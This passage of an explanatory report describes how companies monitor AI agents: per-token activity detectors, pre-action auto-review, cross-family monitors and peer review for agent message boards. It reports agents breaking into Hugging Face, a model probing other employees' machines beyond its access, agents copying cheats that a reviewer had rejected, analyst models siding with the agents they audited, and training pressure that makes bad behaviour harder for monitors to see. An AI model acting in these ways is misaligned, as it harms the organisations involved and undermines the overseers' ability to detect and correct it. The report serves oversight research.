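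Before July, OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its agents, but not of those in the ExploitGym runs. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system OpenAI outlines, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the agents it monitors, although this varies a lot between jobs.

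OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the incident is not a fair test of how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour. Alerts also have to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not.

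A separate tool, auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. Auto-review can block an action or prompt a person to confirm it, so it could have prevented harm rather than only reporting it.

In another test, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which a model working inside the company had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses deserves more concern than that rating suggests. When the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, it began exploring other machines and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. This did no harm on its own, but the boards in May and July were also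 started by agents that lacked something they needed and went looking around shared systems. An action that is minor for one agent can therefore be an early sign of trouble in a group.

### Reading the group as a whole

As far as Anderson knows, every monitoring method in current use examines agents one at a time, which can fail when a harmful job is split among several agents. A monitor that read the whole board could catch what no single agent's record shows. Chidichimo's experiments give this some support, because models that read an entire conversation did fairly well at predicting violations and choosing which messages to remove. However, those conversations were far shorter than the July board.

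In the July investigation, METR spent about $400,000 in API credits on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, and still had to leave most of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". At that rate, reading the records of 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine screening should cost much less per agent than this detailed reconstruction after the event, but it would also miss more.

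An auditor with a limited budget can't read everything and may miss important evidence. Starting with the board would probably make sense, because the July posts were short and in one place, while many of the transcripts ran to millions of words. Simple text searches gave METR some of its most reliable figures, and a suspicious exchange on the board could direct the auditor to the few transcripts worth reading closely. The auditor would still need those transcripts, because the board can't show which posts an agent read or why it acted.

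Anderson also recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, because whatever leads the agents astray could affect a closely related monitor in the same way. Developers usually use a different model already, but seldom one from another family. METR's AI analysts mostly shared a model with some of the July agents and tended to side with them, which is consistent with Anderson's argument. But a model from another company might have done the same after reading millions of words by one author. Comparing related and unrelated monitors on the same transcripts would show whether the model family made the difference.

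Monitoring agents with a model from another family has practical drawbacks. A company would have to show its agents' private reasoning to a competitor's model, and OpenAI considered such reasoning sensitive enough to limit how much of it METR could quote. Commercial models also refuse some of this work, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack. An open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids both problems but may be less capable than the agents it monitors. Nobody knows yet whether persuasive ideas on a board could spread to the monitors that read it.

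Adding monitors doesn't remove the incentive to misbehave. Anderson cautions that as long as bad behaviour earns high rewards, training against a monitor pressures models to make that behaviour harder to see. This is a good reason to fix the tasks and scorers too.

### Reputation, review and dissent

Neither more trust nor more scepticism would fix both the gullibility and the neglected facts in Anthropic's experiments, so Anthropic looks to the institutions that people use. People who manipulate others risk their reputations. Courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. Peer review lets a reviewer who may disagree challenge an author's claims. These institutions change what people gain by speaking honestly or dishonestly, and they catch some mistakes, but they don't make anyone a better judge of the truth.

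Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation at stake, nowhere to contest a decision and no peers who remember how they behaved before. Reputation would be hard to build because anyone can copy an agent, and its run may end before its reputation affects how others treat it. Attaching the reputation to the model, or to the person or company that runs it, might work better, but then a thousand copies would share the blame for one bad run. Either way, posts would need reliable signatures, which the July board lacked for most of the time it ran.

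Peer review is easier to arrange. Anthropic used it in the search for security flaws, but did not run the same group without review, so we can't tell how much it contributed. A review system also has to hide rejected methods from other agents, because Vaid's agents often copied cheats they knew a reviewer had rejected.

A board could protect dissent by collecting each agent's facts and opinion before showing it anyone else's, and by keeping objections visible after a vote. This would counter both conformity and the neglect of facts that only one agent knows. Human committees often take this precaution, and researchers could test it in Anthropic's hidden-fact scenarios, where groups from most models did worse than chance.

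Such procedures take up time that agents could spend on the task. Anthropic observes that explaining something to another agent takes an agent about as much work as doing it, so meetings and reviews could take up a larger share of the total work than they do among people. A reminder might provide some of the same benefit with less work. Every model Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't necessarily evidence, but did not act on this unless prompted.
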